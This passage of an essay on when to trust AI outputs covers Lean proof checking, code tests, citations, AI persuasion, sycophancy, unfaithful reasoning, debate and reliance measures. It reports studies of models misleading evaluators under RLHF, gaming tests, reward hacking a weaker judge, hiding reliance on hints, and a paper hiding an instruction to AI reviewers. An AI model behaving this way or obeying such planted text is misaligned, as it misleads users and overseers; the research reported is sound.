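2. The author writes a proof. Automated tools can fill in routine steps, and a language model can write all of it.
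3. Lean expands the proof into a complete chain of elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If any step fails, it rejects the proof.
5. The reader asks Lean to list every axiom the theorem depends on. The list exposes extra assumptions, including the placeholder "sorry", which authors use to leave a gap in a proof.

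The reader has to trust the kernel, but not whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Lean has had bugs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The reader also has to accept the axioms, which in most Lean proofs are close to those mathematicians use anyway. Finally, he has to check that the formal statement means what he thinks it means, which the kernel can't do.

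Suppose a bank wants a proof that no withdrawal can leave an account below zero. A programmer represents the balance and the withdrawal as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and states the theorem as

balance − withdrawal ≥ 0

Lean correctly accepts a one-line proof. But natural numbers can't be negative, so in Lean their subtraction stops at zero, and 30 − 50 equals 0. The theorem therefore holds even when a customer with $30 withdraws $50, so it doesn't protect the bank against overdrafts.

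Careful people also make mistakes when they formalise theorems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers statements from 50 papers, which people formalised by hand and reviewed before AI models audited them. The audit found mistakes in 11 of the formalisations. In 7 other cases, it found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The dataset paper also reports that contributors to FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, have merged 511 fixes for statements that didn't match the intended mathematics.

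### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

If a result has a Lean proof, a reader who has checked the statement and the axioms can accept the theorem without trusting OpenAI or its model, but can't infer that the accompanying paper is sound. For example, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of the correct value, 1. When asked to turn the argument into Lean, the chatbot used the right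 factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, although the written proof was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI published in September. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

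A Lean proof doesn't show that a result is new, either. In August, OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

If a result has no Lean proof, a specialist can still read the written proof and accept the theorem on its merits, but some of the papers are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

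Readers who can't follow the written proof have to rely on OpenAI's record. Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew a manuscript with a sign error and two others that relied on it, and it revised 14 more, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. About half of the 722 manuscripts were unverified at release, so the three withdrawals don't give an error rate. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

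A non-specialist can treat an unverified manuscript as evidence that its theorem is true, but not as a proof to build on. The risk of error grows when manuscripts depend on one another. If a manuscript relies on two others that are also unchecked, and each of the three independently has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all three are sound is about 73%.

Independent checks reported since then cover small parts of the release. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and just one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI checker his group helped develop, found mistakes in 11 of the preprints. A mistake in a proof doesn't make its conclusion false, but the proof needs repair before anyone should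 rely on it.

Verification can go much faster when the whole proof is in Lean. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof. They used several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

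Nobody can consider 17 million lines one by one, so this proof isn't transferable in Easwaran's sense. But anyone with enough computing power can run the checkers, and needn't take the word of Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. Accepting OpenAI's claim to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound depends much more on trust. According to Hindustan Times, the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so for now everyone else can only defer.

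### What tests show about code

Most programs don't come with proofs, so programmers usually test them by running them on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the right answers. A passed test shows that the program works on the tested input, but it is evidence about other inputs only if the program is likely to handle them the same way.

Suppose a chatbot writes a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The function is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a programmer could test all 199 and find no mistakes. But it is wrong for 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A programmer who knows the rule would see the problem as soon as she read the code. If she has the chatbot write the tests too, they may list 2100 as a leap year, and the faulty function will pass.

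*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Jiawei Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much ordinary tests miss. It expanded the tests for a standard set of 164 small programming problems about 80-fold. The success rate of GPT-4, then a leading model, fell from 88% to 76%, so about one in seven of the programs that passed the original tests was wrong. Newer models write better code, but a short list of tests can still miss errors. Tests can also be too strict, like those in SWE-bench Verified that rejected correct solutions.

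Tests also cover only what somebody thought to test. A program that sorts a customer list correctly may also send a copy to a stranger, which tests of the sorting would miss. If an AI system can see the tests and retry until it passes, it may write code that works on those tests and little else, so a careful user keeps some tests hidden from it.

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program, and Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify software. But somebody still has to state correctly what the program should do, and the error in the overdraft theorem was in that statement.

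### Checking citations

Suppose Tom's chatbot cites a cardiology paper for its advice about decongestants. Tom can check whether the paper exists by searching for its title. He has to read it to find out whether it supports the advice, and he may discover that the study included only people with healthy hearts. Even if the paper supports the advice, it may be unreliable, and to judge that he has to use the signs available to a novice, such as what other cardiologists think of it.

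Invented references have become more common even in published research. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to Retraction Watch. They found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. These figures cover only published papers, so they don't show how often chatbots invent references.

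A chatbot may cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues used an automated system to compare about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven language models' answers to 800 medical questions. Doctors independently assessed a sample. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its cited sources didn't support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers weren't fully supported.

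*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports an audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They judged about 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistants separated fact from opinion, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was seriously deficient in 31% of the answers, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

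An assistant can give an accurate answer and link to the wrong page, so the 45% isn't the share of answers that were false. But a reader who follows that link can't confirm the answer. The broadcasters have an interest in the result because AI assistants compete with their news sites. The AI companies have since replaced the systems the broadcasters tested.

Neither of these audits would have caught a chatbot that accurately cited a bad source. Retraction Watch describes an editorial in an education journal, by the journal's own editors, in which at least nine of 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or author names. Before the publisher retracted it, a chatbot could have cited the editorial, reported its contents correctly, and still misled its user.

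### What checking costs

Checking is worthwhile only if it takes less effort or is more reliable than doing the work. To find the factors of 8,633 by hand, you might have to try 24 primes, but you can check the answer with one multiplication. Some other work takes nearly as long to check as to do.

Suppose a lawyer needs six hours to write a memo and two hours to check one by a chatbot, whose memos are sound 80% of the time. If she writes her own whenever she finds a serious mistake, she spends 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.2 hours on average. If checking took five hours, the average would be 6.2, and she would do better to write every memo herself. In general, if checking takes *c* hours, doing the work takes *d*, and the system is right with probability *p*, checking saves time only when

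c < pd

This assumes that she catches every bad memo. If she misses one in five, about 5% of the memos she accepts will be bad. If only 2% of her own memos are bad, checking memos instead of writing them saves her time but makes her less reliable.

AI systems can reduce the work of formalising proofs. In 2025, the mathematician Floris van Doorn said that formalising a one-page textbook proof took days or even weeks, as Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports. By October 2026, one AI prover had produced Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 statements in the dataset described in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, according to that paper. People still have to check that the statements are right, but this usually takes much less work than writing the proofs.

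Anyone who relies on a check has to trust the checker. Liu describes a number theory paper that three leading AI systems reviewed over 12 rounds without finding an error, but OSVerify then found one. Authors can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer. Retraction Watch reports on a paper with an instruction to AI reviewers to give a good review, hidden in a figure in tiny text that matched the colour of the graph. Users of an AI reviewer therefore need to know its record, including on papers whose authors tried to fool it. Lean's users have to trust its kernel too, but the kernel applies the same fixed rules to every proof, so all of them benefit when experts examine it.

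## Arguments selected to persuade

Someone who reads an argument in ordinary language is also checking it, but much less reliably than Lean's kernel checks a proof. Suppose half of the arguments a reader meets are sound, and he accepts 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. If he accepts an argument, the probability that it is sound rises from 50% to

(0.90 × 0.5) / (0.90 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 90%

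Suppose the arguments come from someone who chooses them because they convince readers like him, and he accepts 60% of her unsound arguments. The same calculation gives 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60), or only 60%.

A selected argument is one that its author chose because it convinces its audience, whether or not its conclusion is true. A reader may find no fault in it, and the same words could have come from an author who didn't select for persuasiveness. Because he can't tell for certain how good the argument is, he needs to know what its author wants and how skilled she is. An author who wants to mislead him but argues clumsily may get no more than 10% of her unsound arguments past him. If he thinks an author is as likely to select for persuasiveness as not, he should be 72% confident in an argument he accepts.

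An author who can make many attempts doesn't need much skill to persuade a reader. If each unsound draft has an independent 10% chance of convincing the reader, there is a 61% chance that at least one of nine drafts will. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI system can write many candidate replies and pick the most persuasive, much as a politician might with a team of speechwriters. Selection does little harm to formal proofs, because a sound proof checker rejects invalid proofs no matter how many are submitted.

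### How well AI systems persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

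The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were hardly more likely to feel that the other side had made things up when a larger share of its claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05). The effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

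These results don't mean that the AI systems' claims were mostly false, and some models were more accurate than the human persuaders. But selecting for persuasiveness can lower accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues and checked more than 466,000 of their claims. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also reduced accuracy.

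Policy questions have no answer key, so they can't show how often people accept good and bad arguments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Students answered them and then discussed five with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, true or false. In the first conversation, students who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. If the model is equally likely to be right or wrong, a student it has just persuaded should be 84 / (84 + 57), or about 60%, confident in its answer.

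The student in that first conversation had felt confident about the question. When students were unsure, they accepted 76% of the model's true answers and 82% of its false ones in the first experiment. The difference could be due to chance, but the similar rates suggest that being persuaded gave students no information about whether an answer was true.

The students used the model's record to protect themselves only when the researchers told them the right answer after each conversation. With this feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of students on the fifth question, compared with 95% for a model that had always been right. Without feedback, the two models persuaded 89% and 90%.

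### Training on approval

Most chatbots aren't instructed to argue for false answers, but developers often train them on human approval. People rate answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what people rate highly. If the raters can't always recognise mistakes, this training can select for persuasiveness without anyone intending it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made two small models better at getting people to accept wrong answers. In one experiment, evaluators read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. After the training, they accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers, up from 41%, although the model was hardly more accurate. Their overall error rate rose from 43% to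 58%, which is worse than random guessing. The model had learned to pick out favourable evidence or invent it. The other model, which wrote code, learned to produce faulty programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators usually ran.

Those models are now old, and the evaluators were in a hurry, but the same problem has appeared in a newer model with an AI system as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. As training went on, the judge approved more solutions while fewer of them were correct. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) likewise finds that rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs substantially increases misconduct such as fabrication, but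 that better-designed rewards can make a model both more honest and more persuasive.

### Sycophancy

Users also tend to approve of agreement. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so a sycophantic chatbot's conclusion depends on the user's own opinion. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the default version of GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective or to flatter. On one set of opinion questions, the default version agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time, and the objective version 55%. On factual questions, after a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different answer, the default version was right 60% of the time, the objective version 82%, and the most sycophantic version only 9%.

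People who used the objective version nevertheless rated it less respectful and less satisfying than any other version, and less trustworthy than the default. A company that follows its users' ratings therefore has a reason not to make its chatbot more objective. It has less reason to add flattery, since users didn't rate the sycophantic versions above the default.

How a user presents a false belief also affects a model's accuracy. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models' accuracy on probability problems fell by 11% on average when the user suggested a wrong answer without justification, and by 34% when the suggestion came with a misleading argument written by another model. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warmer made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals when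 users stated false beliefs.

A sycophantic chatbot's agreement is weak evidence, but its disagreement can be strong evidence. Suppose it agrees with 95% of users who are right and 70% of those who are wrong. A user who is 50% confident that he is right should become only 58% confident if it agrees with him, but drop to 14% if it doesn't. He would learn more from its agreement if he asked without revealing his opinion.

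### When the stated reasoning didn't produce the answer

Suppose Tom tells his chatbot that his cousin, a pharmacist, thinks the decongestant is safe for him. The chatbot agrees and gives reasons about dosage and blood pressure, without mentioning the cousin. If the chatbot agreed only because of what the cousin said, its agreement adds no evidence beyond the cousin's opinion, but the explanation makes it look like an independent opinion.

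Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in an earlier study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions and found rates from 40% to 90%. The models mentioned hints about the user's opinion only 54% of the time.

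By a keyword count, AI models acknowledged hints in about 87% of their "thinking" texts, which users may not see, but in only 29% of their final answers. These rates are rough because different ways of scoring the same cases gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

Experiments that look inside models have given conflicting results on how often models decide on an answer before reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) showed that a model's final answer could be read from its internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. Altering that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer sometimes led it to make up facts to support that answer. By contrast, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models stopped after their first step could answer fewer than 5% of the questions they eventually got right, so the later steps must have mattered.

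Both results can be correct, since *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that the role of written reasoning depends on the task's difficulty. A model may need to write out its steps for a long calculation but not for an easy question. Even on hard tasks, the text may leave out some of the work. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on one task rose from 46% to 57% when it had meaningless filler text to process before answering.

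If Nora has checked an argument, she can use it whether or not the model relied on it to reach its answer. If she can't check it, she might hope that it at least shows what influenced the answer, but these experiments give her little assurance that it does. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, detected hidden reliance on hints more reliably from a model's internal activity than from its completed reasoning. Developers can examine that activity, but ordinary users have no access to it.

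### Whether explanations help

Explanations make the answers a reader accepts more trustworthy only if they raise his acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than his acceptance of wrong ones. Suppose that without explanations, he accepts 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half of all answers are right, 75% of those he accepts are right. If explanations raise those rates to 90% and 45%, he accepts more right answers, but only 67% of the answers he accepts are right.

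In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues chose a final question that each student had answered correctly and confidently, and had the model argue for the wrong answer. A bare statement of the wrong answer persuaded 17% of students, and a conversation persuaded 42%. One advantage of conversation was that confident students accepted true answers more readily than false ones, which they didn't do with bare statements. So explanations can help a judge who already knows something about the question, but they can easily mislead one who doesn't. This may be why explanations made no significant difference on average in the 106 experiments on human-AI combinations.

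### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Supporters of debate hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Suppose an opponent talks the reader out of half of the unsound arguments he would have accepted, and a tenth of the sound ones. His acceptance rate falls from 60% to 30% for unsound arguments and from 90% to 81% for sound ones, so the chance that an argument he accepts is sound rises from 60% to 73%. But if the opponent talks him out of half of the sound arguments too, that chance stays at 60%.

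*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the debates, each side had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser that argued for one of the statements.

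| Judge | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72% | 48% |

The changes for the single adviser and for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Debate helped people, but the 16-point gain may overstate the benefit, because the people who read debates started below 50%. They finished about 9 points higher than the people with a single adviser. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, did much worse after reading a debate, so debate doesn't always help a weak judge.

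Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments that help explain when debate works. Debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, perhaps because each could quote the passages the other left out. When judges had the same information as the debaters, they often did just as well answering alone. In another study, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

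Debate may be more useful during training. Kenton and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment with a second copy of the model, which they rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with this critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy held up for many more rounds of training with the critic, instead of declining as it did without one. But in early trials, as in the contests with human debaters, volume was persuasive in itself. The critic learned to write very long critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words.

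### Asking for the strongest counterargument

A user can set up a small debate by asking a chatbot for the best case against its own answer. The evidence for this is less direct. Kenton and colleagues told some of their critics to present the strongest evidence against a solution, but those critics also had training and a separate judge.

When a user asks a chatbot for an objection to its own answer, the objection is also a selected argument. A capable chatbot can object to almost any answer, so Tom learns nothing from the fact that it has objected. The objection helps him if it contains something he can check. For example, the chatbot might say that the studies behind its advice used higher doses than the one on his packet, and he can look up both figures. If it offers only a general argument about how the drug acts on the heart, he is no better able to judge that argument than he was to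 judge the original explanation.

He should ask for the objection in a new conversation, without saying which answer he hopes for, so that a sycophantic chatbot can't tailor its answer to his preference. He should also decide beforehand how many times he will ask, because if he keeps asking until he gets an argument for taking the decongestant, he has selected the argument himself.

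## Warranted and merely habitual deference

Most days Tom will read his chatbot's answer and act on it without opening a new conversation to ask for a counterargument. That could be sensible use of a good source or just a habit, and nobody could tell which by watching him on a single day.

His deference is warranted if it meets these conditions:

1. The source is reliable on the question.
2. He has grounds for thinking so.
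3. He would stop deferring if those grounds failed.

Deference is merely habitual if a person defers because he is used to it and would continue even if his grounds for deferring disappeared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust uses "warranted" broadly, for trust that is justified, well-grounded or plausible. A narrower definition is more useful here because deference can meet some of its conditions and fail others.

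### A lucky user, a deceived user and a calculator

Suppose a man chooses a chatbot for questions about medicines because he likes its name. Of the ten on offer, three answer such questions correctly 95% of the time and the other seven 60%. He happens to pick a good one, but he has no grounds for thinking it reliable and would trust a bad one just as much. A follower of Goldman's reliabilism might still call his beliefs justified because the chatbot is reliable, but that depends on which process we assess. Believing this chatbot yields a true belief 95% of the time, while the whole process of picking a chatbot by its name and believing what it says yields one only about 70% of the time (0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60%).

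A more careful user looks for official approval before she relies on a diagnostic app. She finds a certificate and a validation study, but the seller has forged both. She has grounds for trusting the app, and she would delete it if she learned of the forgery. Her deference is reasonable and she isn't to blame for it, but it isn't warranted in the sense defined above, because the app is unreliable. A public register of approved apps would have helped her much more than thinking harder.

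Habitual deference can be warranted, so whether someone still checks each answer is a poor test of warrant. The philosopher Duede notes that scientists who use a computer to multiply many large numbers are generally justified in believing the result without verifying it. A nurse who stopped checking her calculator years ago seems to be in the same position. Its answers matched her own sums when she still did them, and millions of other people use the same kind. She would also reject an answer of 7 × 8 = 54, or a dose of 400 tablets for a child.

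A better test is what would happen if the source went wrong. The user has to be willing to stop relying on it, and she has to see some sign of the failure. A broken calculator usually has a blank display or gives an absurd number, but a chatbot's wrong answer about pseudoephedrine looks just like a right one. Tom may intend to stop using the chatbot if it becomes unreliable, but that doesn't protect him if he would never find out. So the nurse's habit could be warranted and Tom's not, even if the chatbot were as accurate as the calculator.

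### The defence of habit

Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that people with limited minds need to rely on many things without thinking about whether they will work. Most philosophers have treated trust as something we direct at people, because only people can have goodwill towards us or make commitments, but Nguyen describes another kind that we can also have in a climbing rope, the ground or a phone's calendar. Someone who trusts in this way tends to accept what the source delivers at once and to brush aside questions about doing so. Strong reasons can still break the habit, but they have to be stronger than they would need to be if she were deliberating afresh.

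A novice climber who keeps telling himself that the rope will hold relies on it but doesn't yet trust it, whereas an experienced climber gives it no thought and can concentrate on the climb. Nguyen thinks reasoning works the same way. Nobody can hold a long argument in mind all at once, so we rely on our earlier conclusions, usually without remembering the evidence for them. If we rechecked every one, we would never finish. Nguyen and his wife keep a shared shopping list on their phones, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it without wondering whether the other made a mistake.

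Nguyen distinguishes between questioning a source in general and questioning a particular piece of information it provides, which suggests that someone can tend to brush questions aside and still be ready to stop deferring. He imagines a researcher, Esi, who studies how memory fails and accepts that her own is fallible, but never doubts her memory of what she had for breakfast.

A hospital can divide the work similarly. Its nurses act on a program's readings without question, while a colleague checks one reading in twenty. Suppose an update raises the program's error rate to 10%. After 300 readings, the colleague will have made 15 checks, with a 79% chance of having found at least one mistake (1 − 0.9¹⁵). After 1,000 readings, the chance is over 99%. The nurses' habit is warranted because the colleague's checks would end it if the program became unreliable.

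Nguyen doesn't defend every such habit. He points out that removing checks makes thinking faster but also lets mistakes spread. He describes a new form of gullibility in people who eagerly build any new technology into their thinking. Google Search, for example, combines parts from thousands of researchers and institutions, and these parts keep changing. Someone who relies on it unquestioningly may not notice when it starts to direct her attention differently. A chatbot has the same problem, since a company can replace the model without changing the chatbot's name or interface.

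Goldberg's *Epistemically engineered environments* explains how people can have grounds for relying on an instrument they have never tested. The social practices around instruments include norms about how reliable the instruments should be. Someone who knows how such practices work can infer that makers probably follow the norms, and therefore that a particular instrument is probably reliable. For example, a parent who buys a thermometer from a pharmacy doesn't need to test it in boiling water before relying on it.

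This kind of justification depends on what other people actually do. Goldberg discusses Bertrand Russell's case of a man who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Philosophers usually say that the man is justified but doesn't know the time, because he is right by luck. Goldberg thinks that if we are entitled to expect people to maintain their clocks, the failure to maintain this one can defeat the man's justification, even though he is unaware of it. That may be too hard on the man, who had good reason to believe the clock. But it explains well why his reliance isn't warranted, and it places the fault with whoever should have wound the clock.

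### What the defence requires for AI systems

Goldberg's argument covers an AI system only if somebody maintains the practices that users rely on. The usual warning that a chatbot's answers may be wrong is honest, but it makes it hard for users to claim they were entitled to expect accuracy. It also doesn't help them decide which answers to check.

A provider would have to publish the kinds of question it has tested the system on, with the results, and repeat the tests after each significant change. Goldberg holds that when an innovation affects how people use an instrument, they are entitled to expect someone to tell them. For a chatbot, this would mean telling users that a new version handles drug questions differently, not just that it is "improved". The provider should also make failures easier to see, for instance by having the system decline questions outside the tested range or give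 confidence figures that match its accuracy.

A provider has an interest in good results, so a regulator would have to arrange independent tests, collect reports of mistakes and have the power to withdraw a system. It would also need a way to reach users quickly, as car makers do in a recall. Otherwise people could go on relying on a system that had lost its approval.

Much of the remaining checking falls to professions. A regulator can't know that a particular hospital has an unusual number of patients with pacemakers, but the hospital's cardiologists can, and they can test the program on those patients. This testing has to be part of somebody's job. If the doctors assume that the hospital checks the program, and the hospital assumes that the manufacturer does, everyone may have an unquestioning attitude toward a program that nobody has checked.

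A program that reads one kind of scan could meet these requirements fairly soon. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject can't meet them for all subjects at once, so the defence could cover only a published list of its uses. For other uses, Nguyen describes a suitable attitude, drawing on the philosopher Katherine Hawley's distinction between distrust and the absence of trust. On an average hiking path, he doesn't test every step, but he looks where he is going as soon as the path gets bumpy.

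### Measuring reliance

Experiments can show whether people stop deferring when a system is wrong. The simplest measures count how often people accept correct and incorrect advice. Researchers usually call accepting an incorrect recommendation over-reliance and rejecting a correct one under-reliance. But someone who accepts correct advice may already have had the right answer. To account for this, the measures described in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compare people's answers before and after the advice. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice. "Relative self-reliance" is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Someone who always copies the system scores 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance.

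Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that counting right and wrong acceptances can lead to contradictory conclusions. When people using an AI system do worse than the system alone, it seems that they should follow it more often. But researchers often find that most of the mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should follow the system less often.

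To avoid this, Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define a person's reliance level as the share of her disagreements with the AI in which she follows it. The appropriate level is that of an ideally rational person with the same information who always picks the answer more likely to be right.

Suppose a doctor and a program disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. In 60 routine cases, the program is right 90% of the time. In 40 unusual cases, it is right only 30% of the time, so the doctor is right in the other 70%. She follows the program in 45 routine cases and 25 unusual ones. Her results compare with other strategies like this:

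| Strategy | Cases in which she follows the program | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep her own answer | 0 | 34 |
| Her actual choices | 70 | 60 |
| Always follow the program | 100 | 66 |
| Follow it 70 times, in the best-chosen cases | 70 | 78 |
| Follow it in exactly the routine cases | 60 | 82 |

The doctor gets 22 fewer answers right than she could have. Guo and colleagues would attribute 4 of these to how often she follows the program, because even a perfect judge who had to follow it 70 times would get only 78 right. They call this "reliance loss". The other 18 are "discrimination loss", which comes from following the program in the wrong cases.

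The doctor needs help recognising unusual cases. Advice to trust the program less would not help her, even though over-reliance looks like the bigger problem when she accepts 22 wrong answers and rejects 18 right ones. If she followed the program only 60 times, in the same mix of routine and unusual cases, her score would fall from 60 to about 56.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern in data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

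In another experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They did better when told how accurate the AI was than when shown highlighted words in the review. Reliance loss was similar in both cases, but people who knew the AI's accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it.

The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain. When every question is different, nobody can observe how often the AI is right on questions just like a given one. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues in effect let the ideal judge know which answer turned out to be right, so some of the loss may consist of mistakes no real person could have avoided. They report that a more cautious method, which groups similar questions, supports the same conclusions.

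### Deferring too much

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough scrutiny. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%. The study shows that people can defer even when they have both the evidence and the training to judge it.

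Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Average diagnostic scores were about 85% with correct advice and 73% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the second group must have scored about 28 points lower, on average, on the other three. The trial was small, and few doctors would meet a system that is wrong half the time, but the training evidently didn't enable these doctors to notice how often the advice was wrong.

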